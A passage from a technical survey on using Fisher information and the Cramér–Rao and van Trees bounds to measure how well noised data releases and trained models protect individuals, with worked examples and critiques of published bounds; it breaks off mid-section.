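Hannun and colleagues tested whether η identifies the people who are easiest to attack by running attribute inference attacks on two datasets. The first covers 4,819 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The model predicts each patient's dose from clinical and genetic traits, and the attacker tries to infer which of three variants of the gene VKORC1 the patient has. The second is UCI Adult, a public dataset with 30,162 usable training records. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the attacker tries to infer whether they are married.

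The stronger attacker knows all the training data except the target's missing attribute. They refit the model once for each possible value and choose the value that gives weights closest to the released ones. The weaker attacker knows the rest of the target's record but sees only the model's predictions, and combines these with how common each value is to guess the missing one. This second method comes from earlier work by Fredrikson and colleagues.

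On the warfarin data, both attacks became less accurate as η fell. The refitting attack's accuracy tracked η closely, while the prediction-based attack's accuracy mostly tracked how well the model predicted doses. With enough noise to lower the average η to about 0.001, the released model resisted both attacks and still predicted doses nearly as well as before.

Hannun and colleagues then computed η for each person's hidden attribute and sorted people by η into ten equal groups. On both datasets, the refitting attack was much more accurate for the group with the highest η than for the group with the lowest.

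This is good evidence that η ranks people correctly, but it does not test the Cramér–Rao floor, which applies to unbiased estimators and not to an attacker who picks from a short list. The ranking works because η is roughly the distance between the candidate models, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For an attribute coded as 0 or 1, with both values equally likely, the refitting attack picks correctly about 69% of the time at an η of 1 and about 98% of the time at an η of 4.

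### Giving everyone the same η

Hannun and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the inequality, which they call iteratively reweighted Fisher information loss (IRFIL). The holder trains the model, computes every person's η, and weights each person's loss in inverse proportion to η, so people whose records leak more count for less in the next round. The holder then retrains with these weights, recomputes η, multiplies each weight by the inverse of the new η, and repeats. If everyone has the same η, the weights stop changing.

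In the experiments, the values of η became equal after a few rounds, but Hannun and colleagues have no proof that this always happens. The table gives their averages, with standard deviations across images, for noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Data and model | η before | η after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 0.040 ± 0.014 | 0.047 ± 0.000 | 100% | 99.8% |
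| MNIST, logistic | 0.027 ± 0.012 | 0.024 ± 0.000 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, linear | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.30 ± 0.00 | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic | 0.32 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.00 | 79.9% | 79.1% |

Equalizing protection changes accuracy by less than one percentage point in every row. But it raises the average η in both linear models, and any image that started below the new common value ends up more exposed than before. On the warfarin and UCI Adult data, the refitting attack became nearly as accurate in the lowest group as in the highest after ten rounds.

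The formula for η after reweighting is also incomplete, because it holds the weights on people's losses fixed even though the holder computes them from the data. Changing one person's age would slightly change everyone's weight, and the equalised η leaves this out.

### Extending the calculation to DP-SGD

The method described so far works only when a single set of weights minimizes the loss, which is not the case for neural networks. In 2022, Guo and colleagues extended FIL to networks trained with DP-SGD.

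The noise at each step has standard deviation σC, where C is the clipping length and σ is the noise multiplier. Let J_t be the derivative of one person's clipped gradient with respect to their record. The Fisher information about the record from step t is J_tᵀJ_t/(σC)². Guo and colleagues omit C, which gives the same result when C is 1. If the record is not in the batch drawn for that step, the information is zero.

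The person's record also affects later steps indirectly, by changing the parameters those steps start from. Guo and colleagues deal with this by assuming the attacker sees every noised gradient. This attacker can work out the parameters at every step, so they learn from each new step only what the person's gradient contributes directly. The information from all the steps can then be added up, and the average total over many training runs is an upper bound on what the final model reveals.

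The random choice of examples helps to hide people, as it does in differential privacy. If each step uses a fraction q of the data and a single step satisfies ε-DP, the holder can multiply the sum by

$$\kappa=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

This reduction is substantial only when each step is noisy enough to hide whether the person took part. Guo and colleagues use the standard conversion ε = 2√(2 log(1.25/δ))/σ, which leaves a small probability δ that the tighter bound fails. With q = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, κ is about 0.03 for a noise multiplier of 10 and about 0.6 for a multiplier of 2. For a multiplier of 1, there is almost no reduction.

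Guo and colleagues also summarize the matrix by its average diagonal entry, which is the trace divided by the number of coordinates d. They call this diagonal Fisher information loss (dFIL). For an unbiased attacker, the variance in each coordinate is at least the inverse of that coordinate's diagonal entry. The average of these inverses is at least the inverse of the average entry, so the mean squared error per coordinate is at least 1/dFIL. This bound is never lower than the floor of 1/η², because the average diagonal entry cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue.

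### The comparison with Rényi differential privacy

Guo and colleagues also used Rényi differential privacy (RDP) to derive a lower bound on reconstruction error that the data holder can compute without looking at the data. If training satisfies RDP of order 2 with parameter ε and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an unbiased attacker's reconstruction has a mean squared error per pixel of at least 1/(4(e^ε − 1)).

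They compared the two floors on a logistic model that separates MNIST zeros from ones, this time using all 784 pixels of each image and adding noise to the finished weights. With σ = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the model classified 99.95% of test images correctly. Its RDP parameter is (2/(nλσ))² = 2.49, which gives an RDP floor of about 0.02. (One version of the paper omits the square and reports ε = 1.58 and a floor of about 0.1.) The dFIL floor was above 1 for every training image.

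For the same model, the RDP floor is at least 40 times lower than the dFIL floor. This is partly because the RDP floor has to hold for the worst possible record in any possible dataset, while the dFIL floor holds only for the images in the training set. The RDP floor also falls exponentially as ε grows, whereas the dFIL floor falls as 1/η².

Guo and colleagues call a mean squared error of 1 "perfect privacy", since guessing any value between 0 and 1 for each pixel does at least that well. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* objects that guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of at most 0.25. On that view, Guo and colleagues' threshold for perfect privacy is four times too high, and a lower bound on the error above 0.25 shows only that an unbiased attack would do worse than guessing 0.5 for every pixel.

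To test the floors against an actual attack, Guo and colleagues cut the noise to σ = 0.00001, far too little for a meaningful RDP guarantee. They trained the model 10,000 times and ran the informed adversary's reconstruction attack that Balle and colleagues had designed for such models, giving the attacker the target's label as well. Images with low dFIL floors had low reconstruction errors, and the attack recovered those with the lowest floors perfectly but failed on those with the highest. Some errors were below the floor, but only for images whose floor was above 1. Guo and colleagues attributed this to the attack's bias.

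The neural network experiments used small convolutional networks on all ten MNIST digits and all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 432 combinations of settings on MNIST and 600 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the RDP floor dropped below 1 once accuracy passed about 95%, while the dFIL floor for the most exposed image stayed above 1 up to 97%. On CIFAR-10, both floors fell below 1 at an accuracy of about 55%, but the dFIL floor then fell much more slowly and was still 0.1 at 64%. An error of 0.1 means a typical miss of about 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is below the blind-guess level, so the floor is informative about an unbiased attack. The floor for the median image was much higher than for the most exposed one.

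### The cost of the calculation

The insurer can calculate η by hand for a one-weight model. For a neural network, J_t is a second derivative of the loss, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the input. If the network has a million parameters and each input is a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers, J_t would have about three billion entries for each record at each step.

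Computing the trace takes much less memory than computing the full matrix, since the holder can do it one input coordinate at a time. Guo and colleagues estimated it by sampling 50 coordinates per step and scaling up the result. The second derivative has to exist everywhere, so they also had to replace the usual ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, with the smooth tanh function, max pooling with average pooling, and the clipping rule with a smoothed one. The smoothed rule lets a gradient exceed the clipping length by up to 11.5%, so they raised ε to match.

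Every training run was then repeated ten times, because the bound is an average over runs. Ten runs give only an estimate of the bound, which could be too high or too low. The data holder also learns the result only after training. With differential privacy, the holder can choose the noise in advance to meet a target ε, but to meet a target dFIL, the holder has to train, measure, adjust the noise and train again.

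These experiments, from 2021 and 2022, used linear models and small networks. Guo and colleagues named the second derivatives as the obstacle to larger ones. The calculation is easier when the holder releases a noised embedding, as Maeng and colleagues do, because the network is already trained and the Fisher information matrix needs only the derivative of the embedding with respect to the private input. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) applies Fisher information to a similar arrangement, in which a user's device runs the first layers of a network and sends the result to a server. It converts the Fisher information into a Shannon information measure of how certain the strongest attacker can be, and reports it per input dimension to allow comparison between systems of different sizes.

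*Privacy Amplification for the Gaussian Mechanism via Bounded Support* (Hu, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2024) studies how η changes when the holder adds Gaussian noise and then forces the result into a fixed range. Hu and colleagues prove that this never raises η and that it helps most for values near or beyond the edges of the range. By their formula, replacing every published age below 0 with 0 and every age above 100 with 100 would raise the floor for a 95-year-old in the age table from 30 years to about 32, and would barely change it for a 50-year-old. The gain is larger for gradients when the holder publishes only the sign of each noised coordinate. The floor then rises by about 25% for a coordinate whose true value is zero and by a factor of about eight for one that is three noise standard deviations from zero. In the second case, however, the published sign still almost certainly reveals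 whether the true value is positive or negative, and Fisher information does not measure this.

For DP-SGD, *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* gives a bound on what training reveals that doesn't require second derivatives. The bound uses only the sampling rates and noise multipliers, so a data holder can compute it before training and for a network of any size. However, it measures information differently and gives an average over the population rather than a figure for each person.

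### Why the floors have to stay secret

η depends on the person's record, so it reveals something about that record. Guo and colleagues say in a footnote that holders should keep η secret in practice.

Publishing the floor for a record can reveal the record itself. Suppose the insurer, to reassure people, publishes that the floor on the error in estimating one customer's age is 80 years. An attacker who knows the other customers' records, and knows that this customer costs $500 more than average, can put the published weight and the amount of noise into the formula for the floor and solve for the age. Only 40 and 50 fit, and the customer is 50. From the published weight alone, the attacker would have learned almost nothing about the age.

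Leaving out the individual figures does not entirely solve the problem. If the insurer adjusts the noise until the most exposed customer has a floor of, say, 10 years, the amount of noise depends on that customer's record, and anyone who learns the amount learns something about the customer. Differential privacy avoids this because a holder can set ε without looking at the data and can publish it. A holder can use FIL to check a model before release, but cannot safely show outsiders the figures that would support a privacy claim.

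## Attackers who already know something about the data

The error floors calculated so far, for noised ages and for trained models, apply to attackers whose guesses are right on average whatever the true value is. Such an attacker has to guess 88 for a 52-year-old who appears in the age table as 88, and −4 for someone who appears as −4. An attacker who knows roughly how old people are would guess differently, usually with an error well below the floor.

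### Pulling a guess toward the average

Suppose the attacker knows from public tables that ages average 40 with a standard deviation of 20. They can move each published age y part of the way back to 40:

$$g(y)=40+w\,(y-40),\qquad 0\le w\le 1 .$$

With w = 1 this is the unbiased guess, and with w = 0 the attacker always answers 40. For a person whose true age is θ, the variance of the guess is 900w² and the bias is (1 − w)(40 − θ), so

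$$\text{MSE}(\theta)=900\,w^2+(1-w)^2(\theta-40)^2 .$$

Across the population, (θ − 40)² averages 400, so the average MSE is 900w² + 400(1 − w)². It is smallest at w = 400/(400 + 900) ≈ 0.31. With this weight, the attacker estimates an age of 55 from a published 88 and 33 from a published 17. The average MSE is 277, which corresponds to a typical error of 16.6 years, well below the "floor" of 30. The calculation uses only the mean and standard deviation of the ages, so it holds even if they don't follow a bell curve.

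An attacker who knows much less can also get an error below the floor. Nearly everyone is between 0 and 100 years old, so the attacker can replace any published age below 0 with 0 and any above 100 with 100. For people in that range, this never moves the guess further from the truth, and it often moves it closer. The table gives the typical error, in years, of four ways of guessing.

| True age | Repeat the published age | Cap it at 0 and 100 | Pull it toward 40 (w = 0.31) | Always answer 40 |
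|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 27 | 17 | 20 |
| 80 | 30 | 24 | 29 | 40 |
| 95 | 30 | 21 | 39 | 55 |

Pulling the published age toward the mean of 40 gives an error below the Cramér–Rao floor for anyone within about 41 years of the mean, so for everyone up to age 81. For older people, it gives a larger error than using the published age unchanged. Capping the published age gives an error below the floor at every age from 0 to 100.

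The data holder's noise still limits how much the attacker learns from the table. Without the table, the attacker's typical error would be 20 years, and the table reduces it only to 16.6. But 30 years is the wrong number to give the people in the table, because it describes an attacker who knows nothing about how long people live.

Hannun and colleagues get this point wrong for a single private value when they write that reducing the variance of a guess adds bias and "will not yield a smaller mean squared error". Their own formula for biased guesses, used above, contradicts this. For a 52-year-old, the pulled guess has a variance of 85 and a squared bias of 69, so its MSE is 154, compared with 900 for the published number. If the private value could be any number, no rule would have a lower MSE than the published number at every possible value. But ages, incomes and pixel brightnesses all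 have limits, so that theorem does not apply to them.

Guo and colleagues illustrate their bound with age. For values between 0 and 100 and a release with a Rényi parameter of 2, an unbiased attacker has an MSE of at least 391, or a standard error of almost 20 years, which they call potentially very meaningful for something like age. In the population of the age table, though, anyone can achieve a typical error of 20 years by always guessing 40. An attacker with an unbiased estimate as accurate as the bound allows could combine it with the population figures and reduce the typical error to 14 years.

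### Several values at once

Hannun and colleagues do acknowledge that their bound on variance fails to limit the MSE when the attacker estimates several values together. The reason is a result that surprised statisticians in the 1950s. Charles Stein showed that, for three or more values with Gaussian noise, a biased rule exists whose total squared error is lower than the unbiased rule's for every possible set of true values. Willard James and Stein published a simple version in 1961. For a list y of d noised values and any fixed list m that the attacker chooses, the guess is

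$$\hat\theta=m+\Big(1-\frac{(d-2)\sigma^2}{\lVert y-m\rVert^2}\Big)(y-m).$$

Noise tends to push the published list y away from m, adding dσ² on average to its squared distance from m. The attacker corrects for this by moving y back toward m, by a lot if y is close to m and by very little if it is far away.

To see that the rule always helps, write x = y − m and μ = θ − m, and subtract c·x/‖x‖² from the unbiased guess. The total squared error is then

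$$d\sigma^2-2c\,E\!\left[\frac{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right]+c^2E\!\left[\frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right].$$

For Gaussian noise, integration by parts turns the middle expectation into (d − 2)σ² E[1/‖x‖²]. The best choice of c is (d − 2)σ², which gives a total error of

$$d\sigma^2-(d-2)^2\sigma^4\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right].$$

The subtracted term is positive for any true values whenever d is at least 3, so a poor choice of m makes the gain small but never turns it into a loss.

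In the age table, an attacker who sets every entry of m to 40 has a typical error of 26 years per person with 3 people, 20 years with 10, and 16.6 years with 10,000. With 10,000 people, the rule multiplies each published age's distance from 40 by 0.31, the same weight as before, even though the attacker did not supply the spread of true ages. The attacker can estimate that spread from the table, because the published ages have a standard deviation of 36, the noise has one of 30, and 36² − 30² is roughly 20². The mean of the published ages is also close to 40, so the attacker can get the whole prior from the release.

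It is hard to keep attackers from knowing something about the data, because holders publish noised records so that others can learn about the population. *On the Privacy Preserving Properties of Random Data Perturbation Techniques* (Kargupta, Datta and colleagues, 2003) describes a method that Agrawal and Srikant proposed for this purpose in 2000. The holder publishes the noised values and the distribution of the noise. An analyst starts by assuming that all true values are equally likely, uses Bayes' rule to work out which true values could lie behind each published one, and averages the results over everyone. The analyst then repeats the process with that average as the new starting assumption until the result settles. This gives an estimate of the distribution of true values, which an attacker can use as a prior for each person.

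The James–Stein rule lowers the total error but not every person's error. A 95-year-old in the large table is better protected than the floor suggests, because the attacker's guess of their age is typically off by 39 years.

### Floors that no sensible attacker would reach

The same problem occurs on a larger scale with images. Guo and colleagues treated a lower bound of 1 on the mean squared error (MSE) per pixel as perfect privacy. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* objects that, when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an MSE of at most 1/4.

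If the true pixel and the guess are both between 0 and 1, the squared error is at most 1, so a floor above 1 cannot hold against any attack that produces a valid image. Consistent with this, when Guo and colleagues ran a real attack, its error fell below the floor only on images with floors above 1. They list the assumption of an unbiased attacker as a limitation of their work, since real attacks can exploit how similar neighbouring pixels tend to be.

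Suppose the holder adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to each pixel, which gives a floor of exactly 1. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4. An attacker who knows a pixel's average and variance across the population can guess the average without seeing the release, with an MSE of at most 0.25. For a single pixel, pulling the noised value toward the average lowers this worst case to 0.2. That is good protection, but it comes from the noise being large compared with the pixel's range, which the floor alone does not show.

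Maeng and colleagues tested the unbiased floor. They drew lists of 784 numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, used a random matrix to turn each list into 10,000 numbers, and added Gaussian noise. One attacker searched for the input that best matched the noised encoding. This attack is unbiased, and its error matched the floor. A second attacker also favored inputs that were likely under the original distribution, which pulled its guesses toward zero, and its error fell below the floor. Always guessing zero gives an MSE of 0.0025, so this attacker can keep its MSE at or below 0.0025 however much noise the holder adds.

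Maeng and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with a small convolutional network as the encoder. The second attacker was now a neural network trained to turn encodings back into images. It did worse than the simple search when the noise was low, but when the noise was high, its error again fell below the Cramér–Rao bound. This led them to propose another bound, which counts the attacker's prior as information and holds on average over the population.

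### Values that move together

The attackers so far have treated each age or pixel separately, but the values in real records are often related, as the twins' ages were. Hannun and colleagues claim that their measure does not degrade with correlated data, but this claim covers only unbiased attackers. That limitation matters more when more of the values are related.

Suppose a clinic publishes each patient's weight for every week of a year, adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 kg to each of the 52 numbers. The Fisher information matrix is 1/225 times the identity, so η is 1/15 and the floor is 15 kg for each weekly weight.

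Most adults' weight changes little over a year. Suppose a person's weight varies from week to week by about 1 kg around their average. An attacker who knows this can average the 52 noisy numbers and guess that value for every week. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 15/√52, or 2.1 kg. With the weekly variation included, the typical error is 2.3 kg, less than a sixth of the 15 kg floor.

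As with the twins, the average is a biased guess, so the theorem still holds. But the claim that the measure does not degrade is misleading. With this kind of noise, the matrix doesn't depend on how the true values are related, so η stays at 1/15 even when the 52 weights are nearly identical and the protection is much weaker than for unrelated weights.

The holder can correct the calculation by choosing the patient's average weight as the private value in advance. The release then contains 52 noisy copies of one value, the information is 52/225, and the floor is 2.1 kg. This works when the holder knows exactly how the values are related. It is much harder for a photograph, where every pixel is related to many others in ways nobody can write down.

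### Filtering the noise out of a table

Researchers found this weakness in noised tables long before anyone computed η. *Geometric Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Outsourced Data Mining* recounts that Agrawal and Srikant measured privacy by the variance of the added noise, and that later work found variance alone to be a poor indicator. For Gaussian noise on a record, the Cramér–Rao floor equals that variance, so the attacks that discredited the earlier measure also work against the floor.

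Kargupta and colleagues developed one of the first such attacks, called spectral filtering. The attacker starts with the covariance matrix of the published table, which records how each pair of columns varies together. Since the noise is independent of the data, this matrix is approximately the covariance of the true data plus the covariance of the noise. Its eigenvectors are directions in which the table varies, and each eigenvalue measures how much the table varies in that direction.

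Independent noise spreads its variance almost evenly over all directions. For a table of m rows and n columns, the theory of random matrices predicts that the eigenvalues of pure noise with variance σ² lie between

$$\sigma^2\Big(1-\sqrt{n/m}\Big)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma^2\Big(1+\sqrt{n/m}\Big)^2 .$$

Real data usually vary mainly in a few directions, which have much larger eigenvalues than the rest. The attacker discards every direction whose eigenvalue falls inside the noise range and projects the table onto the others. Keeping 5 of 35 directions leaves only a seventh of the noise variance.

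Kargupta and colleagues tested this filter on an artificial table with 300 rows and 35 columns, in which each column followed a regular pattern such as a sine, square or triangular wave. For a table this size, the noise eigenvalues should lie between 0.43 and 1.80 times the noise variance. The filter separated the noise from the data and closely recovered the individual values. It also worked on a real sound recording with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 1.3, where the noise was almost as strong as the signal. The attacker needs to know the noise variance, which is public in Agrawal and Srikant's method.

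The filter recovers smooth waves easily, but it would have no correlations to exploit in a table whose columns were unrelated. Huang, Du and Chen (2005), in *Deriving private information from randomized data*, argue that correlation between attributes determines how well such attacks work. Their first attack uses principal component analysis, which, like the filter, keeps only the directions where the data vary most. Their second uses a Bayes estimate, which finds the most likely true values given the published values and the correlations between attributes. In their analysis and experiments, higher correlations made the reconstructions more accurate. *Determining Error Bounds for Spectral Filtering Based Reconstruction Methods* (2008) then derived an upper limit on the error of spectral filtering. This limit guarantees the attacker a minimum accuracy, whereas a privacy guarantee requires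 a lower limit on the error.

Huang and colleagues also proposed a defence, giving the noise a pattern of correlation similar to the data's. The closer the two patterns were, the worse both attacks did. In the clinic's table, the holder could give each patient one large random shift that applies to all 52 weeks, plus a little independent noise each week. Averaging over the weeks would not remove the shift. The false starting point that Farokhi and Sandberg gave the car in their traffic example works the same way.

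The next table compares the two kinds of noise for the clinic, assuming that patients' average weights vary by 15 kg and that the attacker knows this and the pattern of correlation. In both cases, the total noise on each weekly weight has a standard deviation of 15 kg.

| Noise on the 52 weights | Floor from η | Typical error of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Independent each week | 15 kg | 2.3 kg |
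| Correlated in the same way as the weights | 1 kg | 10.6 kg |

The second release protects the patient's weight far better, yet its floor from η is 15 times lower. The combination of values that the release protects least determines η. With correlated noise, that combination is the change from one week to the next, which the noise barely hides. If sudden weight loss is the sensitive fact, because it may indicate an illness, the low floor is a useful warning. If the weight itself is sensitive, a holder who chooses the noise with the higher floor will protect it less.

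### Attackers who learn what images look like

Spectral filtering can find only patterns that a covariance matrix describes, but neural networks can learn much richer ones. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to turn pure noise into a realistic picture by removing a little noise at a time. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) uses one to attack DP-SGD.

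One threat model assumes a powerful attacker who can choose the network and the loss function, as a malicious server might when many devices train a model together. If the network is a single layer and its output is also the loss, the gradient is a copy of the input image. DP-SGD then clips this gradient, which dims the image by an unknown factor, and adds Gaussian noise. The attacker can estimate the factor because images have a limited range of colours.

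An earlier analysis by Ziller and colleagues treated this noisy picture as the attacker's final reconstruction. With noise multiplier σ and clipping length C, it gave an MSE of at least C²σ² per pixel, which is the variance of the noise. Schwethelm and colleagues remove the noise with a diffusion model. They find the step at which a picture would normally contain this much noise, insert the noisy picture there, and run the remaining steps. They use a version of the process that adds no new randomness, so that the result stays close to the original.

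An attacker with a good prior can identify a photograph even when the Cramér–Rao floor is high. Suppose a photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each. The floor is 1 per number, which Guo and colleagues would call perfect privacy. If the attacker has narrowed the possibilities to two photographs that typically differ by 0.25 in each number, the distance between them is 0.25 × √3072, or about 14 noise standard deviations. An attacker who chose the photograph closer to the noisy one would be wrong less than once in a billion tries. Each number gives little information, but the prior lets the attacker combine the evidence from all of them. A diffusion model rules out the overwhelming majority of pixel arrangements, which don't look like anything, though it leaves more than two possibilities.

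Schwethelm and colleagues found that their attack's success depended strongly on how similar the attacker's training images were to the target. None of the theoretical bounds they compared with it captured this dependence well. Ziller's bound is too optimistic for images because it assumes an attacker with no prior knowledge. The main alternative assumes an attacker who picks the target from a list of candidates that is certain to include it, which is usually too pessimistic. Schwethelm and colleagues also show that at an intermediate noise level, the model recovers a person's general characteristics but not the finer details. An error averaged over pixels would not distinguish this result from a harmless blur.

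The attack is limited because a device can refuse to train a network designed to copy its input, and Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that simple countermeasures would stop many attackers of this kind. Diffusion models also produce convincing faces even when they are wrong, so an attacker without the original cannot easily tell which details are real. Other work has developed the method further. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) also runs a diffusion model's denoising steps to recover images from noised gradients. The 2026 attack on text embeddings by Wang and colleagues similarly removes the noise before reconstructing the text.

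### A 2026 protocol that still quotes the unbiased floor

Despite these attacks, new systems continue to describe their privacy through the unbiased bound. One example from May 2026 is *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample*, in which each device sends a noisy version of its only record to a server. The device multiplies its list of d features by 1 − α, adds a cosine wave with a random phase in one direction, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. It sends the result with the outcome to be predicted, which the protocol treats as public. For any unbiased attacker, the MSE per feature is at least

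$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\sigma^2}+\dfrac{\lambda^2\omega^2}{2d\,\sigma^2}+\dfrac{\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2}{d\,\sigma_y^2}} .$$

Here λ and ω are the height and frequency of the wave, β* is the list of true regression coefficients, and σ_y² is the variance of the outcome around its prediction. The last term measures what the public outcome reveals about the features. The wave adds a positive term to the denominator, so for a given amount of noise it lowers the bound, although the paper describes it as an improvement.

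The theorem is explicitly about unbiased attackers, so the value of its bound applies only to them. According to the discussion that follows it, more noise raises the bound, "making reconstruction harder for any attacker". More noise does make reconstruction harder for every attacker, but the bound measures that difficulty only for unbiased ones.

Suppose a device has 10 features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across the population. Let α be 0.5 and λω be 0.25, with the noise chosen so that one message satisfies the protocol's form of differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If we ignore the outcome, the Cramér–Rao bound puts the typical error at 7.2 or more per feature. An attacker who guesses the population average has a typical error of 1, and using the message as well reduces it to 0.99. One message therefore reveals almost nothing about any single feature, but the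 bound greatly overstates the attacker's error.

Training may take many rounds, and the device adds fresh noise to the same record each time. After 100 rounds, an attacker who combines the messages with the population figures has a typical error of 0.59, compared with the blind error of 1. The floor is 0.72, which makes the loss of privacy look smaller than it is.

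## A bound that covers every attacker, averaged over a population

An attacker's error can fall below the Cramér–Rao bound if they use prior knowledge, such as how old people tend to be or what photographs look like. The van Trees inequality accounts for this by adding the Fisher information in the prior knowledge to that in the release. The resulting bound holds for every estimator, biased or not, but only for error averaged over a population.

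### The van Trees inequality

Let π(θ) be the density of true ages in the population. The Fisher information of this prior is

$$J(\pi)=\int\frac{\pi'(\theta)^2}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

It is large when the density changes steeply, as it does when ages bunch tightly together. For a Gaussian with standard deviation τ it is 1/τ². The van Trees inequality then says that for any guessing rule g,

$$E\big[(g(y)-\theta)^2\big]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{E[I(\theta)]+J(\pi)},$$

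where the averages run over both the people and the noise. Gassiat and Stoltz (2024), in *The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam*, trace it to a 1968 book by Harry Van Trees and say that few statisticians knew it until Gill and Levit drew attention to its uses in 1995.

The proof resembles the Cramér–Rao derivation, with an integration by parts in place of the assumption that the attacker is unbiased. Multiply the density of the release by the prior, and take the score of the product:

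$$s_{\text{total}}=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log\big[p(y\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\big]=s(y,\theta)+\frac{\pi'(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)} .$$

For any one published number y, the guess g(y) is a constant. Integrating by parts over θ therefore gives

$$\int (g(y)-\theta)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big[p(y\mid\theta)\pi(\theta)\big]\,d\theta=\int p(y\mid\theta)\pi(\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

provided the product pπ falls to zero at both ends of the range. Adding up over all y yields E[(g − θ)·s_total] = 1 for every rule, whereas the earlier derivation needed an unbiased one. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives E[(g − θ)²]·E[s_total²] ≥ 1. The release's own score averages to zero at each age, so the cross term in the square disappears and E[s_total²] is the sum in the denominator.

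For the age table, the release contributes 1/900 and a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 20 years contributes 1/400. The floor on the average MSE is 1/(1/900 + 1/400) = 277, which is a root-mean-square error of 16.6 years. An attacker reaches this floor by guessing a weighted average of the published age and 40, with a weight of 0.31 on the published age and 0.69 on 40. With a Gaussian prior, this guess is the posterior mean, which is the average age of everyone who could have produced the published number, weighted by how likely each is to have done so. No attack can have a lower average MSE than the posterior mean.

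The next table applies the same sum to other releases.

| Release about one person's age | Floor for unbiased attackers | Floor for every attacker, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One noised age | 30 years | 16.6 years |
| Nine independently noised copies | 10 years | 8.9 years |
| 900 independently noised copies | 1 year | 1 year |
| Noised mean of 1,000 ages (σ = 0.1), other 999 known | 100 years | 19.6 years |

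The prior hardly matters when the release is precise, and the two floors agree. As the release becomes less precise, the unbiased floor rises to figures like 100 years, while the floor that includes the prior stays just below 20 years, the error anyone can achieve without the release. The last column is therefore a much better number to give to the people in the data.

Gassiat and Stoltz also show that the van Trees inequality is itself a Cramér–Rao bound, which explains why it also holds for biased attackers. Suppose every true age were t years lower than the age that produced the release. Every attacker's guesses would then overshoot by t more years on average. Apart from a constant, the overshoot is an unbiased estimate of t, so the ordinary bound sets a minimum for its variance. Gassiat and Stoltz use this to strengthen the inequality by adding the square of the average overshoot to its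 lower bound on mean squared error. An attacker whose guesses average five years too high across the population has a typical error of at least 17.4 years.

*L_q Lower Bounds on Distributed Estimation via Fisher Information* (Chen and Özgür, 2024) extends the inequality from squared error to absolute error and other powers of the error. For the age table, this implies that an attacker's average absolute error is at least 12.6 years. The best attacker's is 13.3 years.

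### What "every attacker" and "on average" mean

The inequality covers attackers who have unlimited computing power and know the noise distribution and the prior exactly, but not attackers who know more about the target than the prior contains. If the attacker knows that the target is a university student, and students' ages have a standard deviation of 3 years, the floor for students drops from 16.6 years to 3. A holder therefore has to choose a prior that reflects what the best-informed plausible attacker would know.

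A bound that covers every attacker has to average over people. Maeng and colleagues point out that for any fixed record, some attack always outputs that record. An attacker who always answers 52 is exactly right about a 52-year-old without looking at the release, so no positive floor on the error can hold for one person against every attack. Because the floor is an average, some people can be much easier to guess than it suggests.

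### Priors with edges

The integration by parts requires the prior to fall to zero at the ends of its range, and the formula can give too high a floor when it doesn't. If ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, for example, the density is flat inside the range, so J(π) appears to be zero and the formula gives a floor of 30 years. An attacker who always answers 50 has a typical error of only 28.9 years, and the best attacker's is about 20.6. The formula omits the information in the edges, just as the Cramér–Rao formula did for evenly spread noise. Gassiat and Stoltz relax almost every other condition but still require the prior to fall to zero at the ends.

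Crafts, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bound Estimation with Score-Based Models*, note that Gaussian, Laplace and many other common priors already meet the conditions. If a prior has hard edges, they smooth them by adding a little Gaussian noise to the private value itself. Any amount of this noise makes the theorem apply, but a small amount can make the floor uselessly low, because the density still drops steeply. For evenly spread ages, noise of 0.1 years gives a floor of about 2.3 years, one year gives 7.2, and five years gives 14.5.

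A holder who knows the prior exactly has a better remedy. Gill and Levit's general form of the inequality lets the holder multiply the prior by a weight that falls to zero at the edges. With a cosine-shaped weight and no blur, the floor for evenly spread ages is 19.7 years, close to the best attacker's 20.6.

The floor can also be far below the best attacker's error when the prior has no edges. Suppose half the people in a dataset are about 20 years old and half are about 60, with a standard deviation of two years in each group. The density is steep around both groups, so J(π) is about 1/4 and the floor is only two years. The best attacker's typical error is over 16 years, because the noise often makes it hard to tell which group someone belongs to. The floor is still correct, but a holder who relied on it would add much more noise than necessary.

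### Noised embeddings and an estimated prior

Maeng and colleagues applied the inequality to noised embeddings. With dFIL, the average diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, their bound for an input of d numbers is

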